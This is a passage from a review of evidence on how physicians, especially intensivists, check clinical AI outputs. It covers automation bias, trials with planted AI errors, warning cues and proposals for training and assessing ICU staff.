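The value of q also differs between cases, because patients the tool gets wrong are often difficult for the physician too. Suppose the physician's own plan is right 80% of the time after rejecting a correct output but only 50% of the time after rejecting a wrong one. Checking the tool with 90% accuracy then loses about 1.1 points instead of gaining 1.4.

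For a yes-or-no output, the formula doesn't need q, because rejecting one answer means choosing the other. The change in accuracy is (1 − a)d − af. In the example unit, 37% of sepsis alerts were correct, so even with the Imperial rates a check would raise the accuracy of the response to an alert by about 42 percentage points. The dispute over human review therefore matters little for today's sepsis alerts, most of which are false, but much more for diagnoses, doses and treatment plans from tools that are usually right.

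Errors also differ in how much harm they do. At 97% accuracy, the check corrects 20 errors and adds 56, so it would still be worthwhile if the errors it corrected were on average about three times as harmful as those it added. That could easily be true of infusions, where the physician may stop a dangerous dose of noradrenaline but make several fluid plans slightly worse. It is less likely for a list of possible diagnoses.

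Finally, checking takes time, which on a busy shift comes from other patients. Ashoo divides checking an LLM's answer into three steps: confirming that its sources exist and contain what it claims, judging whether it has interpreted them correctly, and deciding whether its conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first is quick, but the other two can take as much work as answering the question from scratch.

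### Trials of physicians, AI and the two together

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) started much of this debate, but it tested GPT-4, which is now an old model. In late 2023, 50 US physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through up to six written cases each. Blinded graders scored the plausible diagnoses given, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

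The gap doesn't prove that physicians rejected good advice. The researchers had refined the model's instructions over several rounds, while the physicians wrote their own, and 29 of the 50 had used the chatbot less than once a month or never. The score for GPT-4 alone also came from only three runs, and the margin of error put its lead over the physicians working without it anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

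Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better way of working together would close the gap. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's and comment on the differences. One group saw the AI's analysis first, while the other answered before consulting the AI.

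Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. Working with the AI helped the physicians, but there was no sign that they did better than the AI alone. When physicians answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

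On these two parts of the test, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than the others. This seems to conflict with the advice to record an impression before looking at the output. A likely explanation is that committing to an answer helps physicians notice a wrong suggestion but also makes them hold on to their own mistakes. With an AI that scored nearly 90%, the second effect would outweigh the first. The groups had only 43 and 27 members, and Everett and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for further testing.

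The order also affected the AI, because an LLM that has read the physician's opinion no longer gives an independent one. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how a physician's mistaken reasoning affects models' answers. Eight models in 21 configurations were given 61 published cases, with and without the reasoning of an imaginary physician who had missed the diagnosis. With that reasoning, the models listed the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Even at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 repeated 38% of the physician's suggestions that clinicians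 had rated as risking severe harm.

Telling the three models tested that the physician was unsure restored their lost accuracy. An even simpler precaution is for physicians to leave their impression out of the question and compare it with the model's answer afterwards.

The most recent trial, added in a later update to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-5.4. In it, 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for cases that primary care physicians had referred to specialists. Access to AI improved their plans, but they still scored below many AI systems alone. The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's, so the physicians must also have contributed something that was missing from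 GPT-5.4's.

Leaving out good advice is a form of false rejection that physicians may not notice. However, the scoring was very strict about omissions, including counselling and follow-up, which matter less in the first hour of septic shock. Adding every suggestion would also be a poor rule in an ICU, where each extra drug or scan carries risks. The models were also not safe to follow unchecked, since the 24 AI systems made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, usually by failing to recommend something they should have.

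### Averages across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI in any field. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI (g = −0.35). The second result comes from only 54 experiments. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and people made small checks.

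The same group's 2024 meta-analysis, on which the *JAMA* essay relies, covered mostly older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that humans and AI together did better than the human alone when the human was the better performer (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). This fits the formula, since a more accurate tool leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to reject by mistake. But an average over many tasks cannot show whether intensivists' rejections are selective enough to help. The better of the two is also a demanding standard, because a unit may not know in advance whether the physician or the tool is more accurate.

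The benefit seems smaller for physicians. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians, found an improvement of g = 0.20 over working without an LLM.

The way people use AI may matter as much as its accuracy. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) analyses experiments outside medicine in which people who worked with a chatbot improved even on questions it could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, as most ICU tools do, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they stress that this comparison does not establish cause.

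Evidence from intensive care is scarce. The physicians in these three trials worked on written cases, and none of the trials took place in an ICU. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* tested models on patients admitted to an emergency ICU in Shenzhen between April 2025 and March 2026. Three intensivists decided the correct diagnoses. The models played no part in the patients' care, so the study cannot show what a physician's check would have added. Models newer than GPT-5.4 are already in use. If they are more accurate, physicians will need to be more selective for their checks to remain worthwhile.

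### Teaching physicians when to leave an output alone

Training usually aims to make physicians more suspicious, but it can make care worse if it raises the false rejection rate as much as the detection rate. With a tool that is 97% accurate and the Imperial false rejection rate of 29%, even a check that detected every error would correct 24 errors per 1,000 outputs and add 56. If false rejections fell to 10% and detection were unchanged, the check would correct about as many errors as it added.

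Physicians therefore need practice in accepting correct outputs that surprise them. It helps to distinguish a decision they would not have made from one that would harm the patient. For example, they can usually accept a fluid dose slightly different from the one they would have chosen. Rejecting an output should require a checkable reason, such as an incorrect patient weight.

The physician's next step after a rejection matters just as much. In the formula, physicians fall back on their own plan, but in practice they can often repeat a measurement or call a senior colleague first. If that raised q from 0.8 to 0.95, checking the 97%-accurate tool would raise the accuracy of the final decisions by about 1 percentage point instead of lowering it by 3.6.

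Checking is also most useful when physicians focus on the patients for whom the tool is most often wrong. Suppose a treatment tool is right for 99% of 900 ordinary patients and 79% of 100 unusual ones, such as patients on ECMO, so its overall accuracy is 97%. If physicians have the same rates in both groups, checking everyone lowers accuracy to 93.4%, while checking only the unusual patients raises it to 97.9%.

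The silent run and the error log can show where a tool is weak, and physicians should check its output in those areas. They should also check any output that could lead to serious or irreversible harm, even for an ordinary patient, because one missed error may do more harm than several unnecessary rejections. For example, they should check a recommendation to increase a vasopressor dose by a large amount, however good the tool's record is.

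If other outputs are not reviewed individually, the physician is still responsible for them under the Federation's policy. It would be unfair to expect each intensivist to decide alone, at night, which outputs are safe to leave unchecked. The unit should make that decision in advance, record the evidence for it, and audit a random sample of the unchecked outputs.

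## What training has been shown to change

To show whether a course helps physicians reject more wrong outputs and fewer correct ones, a trial must compare physicians who have taken it with physicians who have not. The main trials of physicians trained in AI could not make this comparison because every participant had been trained.

### Trials in which everyone had taken the course

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what LLMs can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to open ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Half the physicians had access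 to correct suggestions for every case. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that makes the muscles tire. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the motor nerves, and cited an electromyogram (a test of the muscles' electrical activity) that the physicians had never received. Anyone who looked for the electromyogram could have caught the error.

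Physicians given correct suggestions averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some suggestions with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases that contained an error. Some of these physicians may not have opened the wrong suggestions, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

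The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but without an untrained comparison group it cannot show how much the course helped. Untrained physicians given the same planted errors might have averaged 60%, meaning the course helped a great deal, or 73%, meaning it did nothing. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, nevertheless concluded from the trial that automation bias "isn't an education problem". It also attributed the 14-point gap to AI exposure, although both groups had access to the AI and only the errors differed.

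The gap also reflects the benefit of correct advice, as well as any automation bias, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. If physicians would score 70% on these cases unaided and 85% with correct suggestions, a physician who recognised and ignored all three planted errors would still average 77.5%, or 7.5 points less than the comparison group.

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu also object in *NEJM AI* that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. Physicians who received the same wrong diagnosis from a colleague might have done just as badly, and the trial had no such group for comparison. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) provide some indirect support in *AI adoption by human experts*. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection, together with a diagnostic signal labelled either as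 an AI prediction or as a dipstick test of the same accuracy. The physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI prediction than to the dipstick test.

If Zwaan and colleagues are right, lessons on how LLMs work may matter less than practice in checking any claim against the patient, whether it comes from a chatbot, a laboratory or staff on the previous shift. A tool's mistake can still do wider harm than a colleague's, which usually affects one patient, because the tool can repeat it in every unit that uses it.

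An earlier trial in Pakistan had much the same design but led to the opposite conclusion about training. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 58 physicians who completed the study had received LLM training, and they were randomly assigned to work with or without an LLM. Those with access scored 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%. The paper concludes that AI education is critical. But the trial tested the effect of access to an LLM, and untrained physicians might have gained just as much from it.

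This result is hard to compare with the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 raised the median score of mostly inexperienced users by only two points. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work as suggesting that LLMs may help more when physicians also receive training. That may be true, but the US physicians in Goh's trial scored 74% without the LLM, so they had much less room to improve than the physicians in Pakistan. The two trials also took place more than a year apart, in different health systems.

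### Other studies that involve teaching

He, Li and Puranam (2025) came closer to the right design with a field experiment on lung cancer diagnosis. They varied whether 336 medical students had AI during training, during the diagnostic task, or during both. Access to AI at either stage improved performance, and students who had it at both were the most accurate. However, the training used AI to help students learn to diagnose lung cancer, not to catch an AI's mistakes.

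Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, taught 185 second-year medical students about AI's limitations in a lecture. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they seemed to know that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better. Every student attended the lecture, so the results don't show whether more than 26 would have done worse without it.

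Many evaluations of courses do not test error detection. Liu, Chen and colleagues, for example, studied fifth-year medical students before and after a workshop on generative AI and clinical reasoning, but their main outcomes were AI literacy and attitudes to collaborative learning. A student can gain knowledge and confidence from such a workshop and still accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI tool.

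In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that when an AI tool was wrong, trainees made the right decision in 0% of cases, compared with 67% for clinicians who had completed their medical training. None of the participants had any formal education in AI, so this comparison does not show the effect of AI training. Judging by the paper's percentages, the 0% comes from only four decisions. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI literacy training to reduce automation bias, but they did not test any.

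### Asking physicians to judge the tool

Other researchers have tried to change what physicians do when they see an output, most simply by asking whether they believe it. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu gave 20 Japanese physicians 20 written cases, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and allowed three minutes per case. Half of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

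The question did not help. Physicians who answered it diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, against 46% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They detected only 36 of 100 wrong lists, and their false rejection rate was 13%. They also expected the AI to be accurate more often than the other group did (72.5% against 45%), while half the lists contained the right diagnosis. With ten physicians in each group, this difference could also be due to chance.

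Physicians who judged the AI's list of diagnoses correctly were much more likely to make the right diagnosis. But someone who already knows the answer can easily see whether it is on the list, so this doesn't show that better judgement of the AI would improve diagnosis. Sakamoto and colleagues suspect that their question was too general, and suggest asking physicians where the inconsistencies are. They also think it might have helped to tell physicians the AI's accuracy beforehand. They estimate that the next trial needs about 158 participants.

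### Judging before seeing the output

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether judging independently first protects people from a failing tool. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the experiment, it classified 90% of the first ten recordings correctly, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The rest gave their own answer first and could then revise it.

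Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong on these ten, 58% is also the share of AI errors that participants detected. This rate was 52% for participants who judged first and 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Given the spread of the scores, the margin of error for this difference runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. Judging first may therefore have done no harm, but there was no sign that it improved accuracy overall.

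The participants who judged first gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning. After seeing the AI's answers, they changed some of their correct ones to match. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the tool, and Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the tool's reported accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the tool had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

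Physicians in practice have more information than a recording, and few tools deteriorate from 90% to zero within 40 cases. It is also hard to say what caused the final drop, because for the last ten recordings the researchers added a visual trace that did not match the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Even so, the result weakens the case for the first step of the bedside routine, recording an impression before looking at the output. Other evidence on the order is mixed. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians in the dermatology experiment deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, did at least as well when they saw it first.

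The step is still worth keeping, but it should probably also require physicians to name the finding about the patient that justifies abandoning their first impression. The tool's overall accuracy, even if it is 96%, does not count as such a finding.

### Accuracy cues and traffic lights

A warning that appears only with doubtful outputs relies less on the physician's memory and vigilance. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the suggestions. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each suggestion, a confidence rating with a red, orange or green light.

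According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three LLMs each rate their confidence in the suggestion, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if the average is 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the three ratings are 95%, 80% and 65%, the average is 80% and the physician sees a red light.

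Physicians who received the cues scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result so far for any attempt to reduce automation bias in trained physicians. However, the score combines several parts of the physicians' reasoning and includes cases with correct suggestions, so it does not measure how often they caught incorrect ones. The physicians also received both the accuracy figure and the lights, so the result cannot show which made the difference.

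The lights may also work less well in practice. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three LLMs were not especially likely to share them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other LLMs may well make the same one and rate the suggestion highly, which would turn the light green when the physician needs a warning. A better test would use errors that ChatGPT had made itself.

Both groups had completed at least ten hours of training in LLMs, including practice in evaluating the models' answers. The trial therefore shows that physicians with this training could still benefit from a warning. It does not show whether untrained physicians would have understood the lights as well or gained more from them.

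### Withholding unreliable predictions

Another option is to hide a prediction that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. As in the team's 2023 experiment, clinicians considered three possible causes for each patient. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the rest, the software replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

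The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or the software withheld it.

| | Without AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatment, but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians still missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they had without AI. Perhaps they took a blank as a sign that the condition was absent, or the predictions still on the screen drew their attention to other diagnoses. All the clinicians who saw blanks had ticked a box confirming that a blank did not mean the AI had ruled the condition out, so a one-line explanation was evidently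 not enough.

The benefit was also small for physicians. Their accuracy fell by 10 points with wrong predictions and recovered by only 2 when the software withheld them. For nurse practitioners and physician assistants, it fell by 18 points and recovered by 13. The experiment also favoured the software, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A tool in clinical use would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would still show some of them.

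When the software withheld predictions, clinicians who had used decision support tools before missed 2 percentage points more of the needed treatments than without AI, while those who had never used such tools missed 13 points more. Experience may have taught the first group what a withheld prediction means. But they were also older, more often male and more often physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for statistical significance. They suggest that formal training might reduce missed treatments, which would be worth testing in a trial.

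In an ICU, misunderstanding a blank result could cause serious harm. If a sepsis tool gives no score for a patient on ECMO because its scores are unreliable in such patients, the physician may see the empty field and think less about sepsis. The screen should at least display "not assessed: examine for sepsis".

### A tutor that asks questions

Physicians seem to resist a wrong output best when they have their own answer. Teaching that improves diagnosis might therefore also improve error detection, even if it doesn't cover automation bias. A 2026 preprint by Fan and colleagues, which Bihorac describes, compared two kinds of AI tutor for fourth-year medical students in China. One gave answers on request, while the other withheld answers and asked students to explain their reasoning.

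A week after access to the tutors ended, the students had to diagnose one difficult case. Of those who had started with the questioning tutor, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The researchers analysed 389 of the 496 randomised students. If the students who dropped out of the questioning group were weaker than those who dropped out of the other groups, dropout rather than the tutor would explain some of the difference.

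A single case is weak evidence about diagnostic skill in general, and the students did not have to reject a wrong suggestion from an AI. The result is still a reason to be careful about how trainees learn with AI. A resident who asks a chatbot for the diagnosis on every round may get less practice in the judgement she needs to notice its errors. Bihorac, who teaches AI in medicine, would choose a tutor that lets students work through the case and asks about any finding they overlooked.

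### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to AI training or no training and then measured how often they rejected wrong outputs.

| Study | What differed between the groups |
|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians | Correct or partly wrong suggestions |
| Earlier trial in Pakistan | Access to an LLM |
| Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians | Accuracy cue and traffic lights |
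| He and colleagues | AI in learning, in practice or in both |
| Hayden and colleagues | No separate comparison group |
| Sakamoto and colleagues | A question about the AI's list |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Wrong predictions shown or withheld |

Radiology has many experiments with wrong AI suggestions, but the same trial seems to be missing there. The American College of Radiology's *AI powered learning for smarter radiology education* argues for structured programmes in which radiologists learn from AI's mistakes. The idea is sensible but still needs testing.

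Weak evidence from aviation suggests that training may prevent some automation errors better than others. The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, rates training in human-AI interaction as fairly effective against errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, but less effective against errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the automation gave no warning. The distinction comes from research by Mosier and Skitka that included professional pilots. If the same pattern holds in intensive care, physicians might learn to reject an obviously wrong dose of noradrenaline more easily than they learn to recognise sepsis when the tool gives no alert.

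Intensive care needs a trial that randomly assigns physicians to a course on checking AI outputs or to an equally long course on another subject, such as ventilation. Both groups would then use the same tool to assess the same simulated patients. Most of the tool's outputs should be correct, and its errors should range from obvious to subtle and include omissions, such as a missing alert. The people scoring the physicians should not know who took which course. Testing everyone again after six months would show whether any effect lasts.

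Such a trial is feasible. Suppose each physician assesses 20 outputs, five of them wrong, and the researchers want to detect a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of wrong outputs that physicians recognise. With 80% power at the 5% significance level, they would usually need about 149 assessments of wrong outputs in each group. But one physician's answers tend to resemble each other, so five answers from the same person provide less information than five from different people. With a modest correlation of 0.2, each group would need about 268 assessments, or 54 physicians.

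Measuring whether training makes physicians reject more correct outputs takes a larger trial than measuring whether it helps them detect errors. With 54 physicians in each group and a false rejection rate of about 20%, the margin of error for a change in that rate would be nearly 8 percentage points either way. If the tool is 90% accurate and physicians' own plans are right 80% of the time, a 15-point rise in detection would add 12 correct decisions per 1,000 outputs, but an 8-point rise in false rejections would remove about 14. The trial could therefore show a clear improvement in detection without revealing that the course had made care slightly worse. Narrowing the margin to 4 points would take roughly 390 physicians in all, probably from several hospitals.

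A hospital that plans to train everyone anyway can learn something about the course's effect at less expense by drawing lots to decide who takes it this month and who takes it in three months, then testing both groups just before the second course begins. The groups will usually be small, but hospitals that use the same test could combine their results.

### Teaching better or redesigning the tool

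One conclusion researchers have drawn from physicians' failure to catch errors is that teaching must improve. Nguyen and colleagues, writing about sepsis care, recommend simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, structured searches for contradictions, and pausing to think when the output conflicts with the patient's physiology. These methods resemble clinical work more closely than a lecture on how LLMs work does, and there are good reasons to expect them to be more effective. So far, though, the case for them rests on reasoning and on studies of other interventions.

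The other conclusion is that the tool should change. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. It notes that designers can improve an AI system but cannot regulate what physicians tell one another. Schlicker and colleagues want tools to show how uncertain they are, and want hospitals and developers to watch for malfunctions that individual physicians are poorly placed to see. A weekly audit would quickly have found the decline that most of their participants missed.

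The evidence for redesign is better because researchers have at least randomised people to it. The traffic lights improved physicians' scores, and withholding predictions reduced unneeded treatment. But these results also show that changing the screen can have side effects, and that the effect depends on the details of the design. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists relied on an LLM more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step, but were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed several possible diagnoses. Zewe notes that the primary care physicians in the dermatology study, by contrast, did best when shown only a prediction. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a display that worked in one specialty will work in its ICU.

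Redesign is also possible only where the hospital or vendor controls the display. A unit can change how its sepsis alert looks, but it has little influence over a general chatbot that a resident uses on her own phone. For that use, the physician's own habits may be the only protection, so it is more urgent to find out whether training improves those habits. For tools the unit does control, it makes sense to fix known display problems first and then teach staff what the display means. For example, if the software can show that the lactate behind a score is 11 hours old, physicians should not have to remember it.

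Teaching physicians only to be suspicious would be a poor substitute for either. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, roughly a third of the Danish physicians already largely ignored the AI's prediction.

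## Building the programme and assessing trainees

Physicians already use these tools, so hospitals cannot wait for the missing trial. For now, each programme has to rely on reasoning and weaker evidence to decide who should learn what, and test its own trainees to find out whether the teaching worked.

### Who needs to learn what

Teng, Tsuei and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating adaptive expertise in critical care*, want ICU teaching to concentrate on checking the outputs of machine learning tools under time pressure. This is a different team from the one that gave medical students misleading explanations. They say that clinicians do not need to code but must understand common failures of these tools, such as bias, invented statements, omissions and drifting calibration. Trainees should also learn to work competently without a tool when it is unavailable or untrustworthy.

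Deliberato and colleagues focus more on who will look after the tools, and argue that every ICU needs access to a clinician-informatician, someone trained in both patient care and health information systems. They propose fellowships of one to two years covering ten core competencies, from decision support and data standards to privacy law and project management. Many countries have few such people. The United States has more than 60 accredited fellowships, but the UK and Canada have no national board certification, and Brazil's medical boards do not recognise the field. Most existing programmes began before AI was in wide use.

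Bignami, Darhour and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, would adapt the teaching to four kinds of learner, ranging from experienced clinicians who know little about AI to new intensivists with a strong AI background but limited clinical experience. These two groups need very different courses. A consultant with 25 years' experience may see at once that a noradrenaline dose is absurd but not know that a tool can reuse an old lactate result. A new intensivist who has built models will think of the lactate, but may have treated too few patients in septic shock to question the dose.

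All three papers are expert opinion, and they are easy to reconcile because they mostly deal with different groups of people. Everyone who acts on a tool's outputs has to be able to check them, but sending every intensivist on a year-long informatics fellowship would be impractical. Nobody can safely recalibrate a model after an afternoon's teaching, but three tiers of training would cover the work.

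| Tier | Who | What they must be able to do | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intensivists | Everyone who acts on outputs | Check outputs against the patient, accept correct ones, report errors, work without the tool | Two to four days in the fellowship year, then a yearly refresher |
| Unit leads | One or two intensivists per ICU | Question vendors, run a local validation with a statistician, read the error log, teach colleagues | One to two more weeks, then about half a day a week for the job |
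| Specialists | A clinician-informatician, whom several ICUs may share | Repair data feeds, recalibrate models, manage versions and monitoring | A fellowship of one to two years |

A hospital without a specialist can start with a committee. Deliberato and colleagues suggest an ICU informatics subcommittee co-chaired by an intensivist. Bignami and colleagues want each unit to have a multidisciplinary support team and a written declaration of how the unit uses AI and plans to govern it. The declaration would also help the course designer, who needs to know which tools trainees will encounter.

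### What critical care societies offer

Neither of the main critical care societies in Europe and the United States appears to require intensivists to learn how to check AI outputs. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) does offer many optional activities and resources. According to ESICM's *Data Science*, its data science section holds monthly meetings, and free webinars and podcasts cover subjects such as LLMs in the ICU. The section also wants at least one intensivist in every European ICU to be its contact, and this person would be an obvious candidate for unit lead.

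In the United States, a task force of the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) has agreed on 541 skills that every adult intensivist should have. Tisherman (2026), who co-chaired the task force, does not mention AI in his account of the list, *Task Force Establishes Core Skill Set for Adult Critical Care Medicine*. The list is not binding, but the task force hopes that the bodies that accredit programmes and certify physicians will consider it. US intensivists train separately in surgery, anaesthesia, internal medicine and other specialties, but Tisherman estimates that 80% to 90% of what they learn in a fellowship is the same. One course on checking AI outputs could therefore serve all of them.

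SCCM also offers *Deep Dive* (2025), an optional online course on AI that takes 2.75 hours. Physicians who score 70% on the final test can count it towards keeping their certification. The course's objectives are to recognise uses of AI, examine how hospitals introduce it, describe the obstacles and explain the ethical and legal issues. None of these involves finding an error in an output, so passing is weak evidence that a physician can find one.

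Endoscopy is further ahead than critical care in training doctors to use AI. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) sets out the European specialist society's position on what endoscopists should learn before and after they start using AI. The curriculum begins with competence in ordinary endoscopy, then covers AI principles, cognitive biases and over-reliance. It also includes continuous monitoring of performance once the tool is in use. Critical care could use the same structure but would need more varied practice, because an intensivist may deal with a risk score, a self-adjusting ventilator and a chatbot on the same shift.

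### The EU's AI literacy duty

The AI Act's literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities were due to begin enforcing it on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. Amendments that weakened the duty took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The stricter original version therefore lapsed a week before enforcement was due to begin.

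Hospitals must support the AI literacy of both staff and contractors, taking into account what they already know, where they will use the system and which patients it will affect. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that this duty also covers general chatbots. The law does not require hospitals to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge, use a standard course, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer.

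The regulator nevertheless recommends recording what each course covered, how long it lasted and who attended, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if a patient is harmed. It suggests teaching in three stages: the basics of data and AI, then the particular systems in use and their risks, then training for each role. The last two stages fit the tiers above quite well. But a hospital could comply without testing whether its intensivists notice wrong outputs, so it should not treat attendance records as evidence of skill.

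### A 30-minute appraisal workshop

The easiest exercise to start with needs only slides, a facilitator and the trainees' own phones. Stephenson, Daum and colleagues ran it six times for internal medicine residents at the Mayo Clinic between July and December 2025 (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2026). It replaced one of the residents' four journal club sessions, so it added no time to their timetable.

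The facilitator spends two minutes on why the subject matters and reminds everyone not to enter details that could identify a patient. The next eight minutes cover bias, other limitations and how to write a prompt. Residents then spend ten minutes asking an LLM of their choice about a fictional patient and comparing the answers in groups of two or three. The answers usually differ. After a short discussion, the facilitator spends eight minutes introducing a method for appraising the answers, and the last two minutes cover how to match the amount of checking to the clinical risk.

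Residents check a model's answer by repeating or rephrasing the question to see whether the answer is stable, comparing its claims with guidelines or published studies, and deciding whether it suits the patient. The comparison with outside sources is probably the most useful check, because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly and its estimates of its own uncertainty are unreliable.

Of 72 eligible residents, 53 answered a survey before the workshop and 44 answered one afterwards. The share who felt confident they could appraise AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%, and the share worried about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. Nine in ten of those who rated the session gave it 4 or 5 out of 5.

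These results show that the workshop is practical and popular, but nobody tested whether residents became better at finding errors. The surveys were also anonymous, so changes in individuals could not be tracked. A physician who becomes more confident without becoming more skilled could even check less. Stephenson and colleagues found that one of the AI tools became more consistent during the project, which made it harder to find cases that exposed its limits. They recommend updating the cases regularly and basing them on decisions with closely balanced risks and benefits. An ICU could use a case about whether to restart anticoagulation after a bleed.

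### Auditing a familiar score

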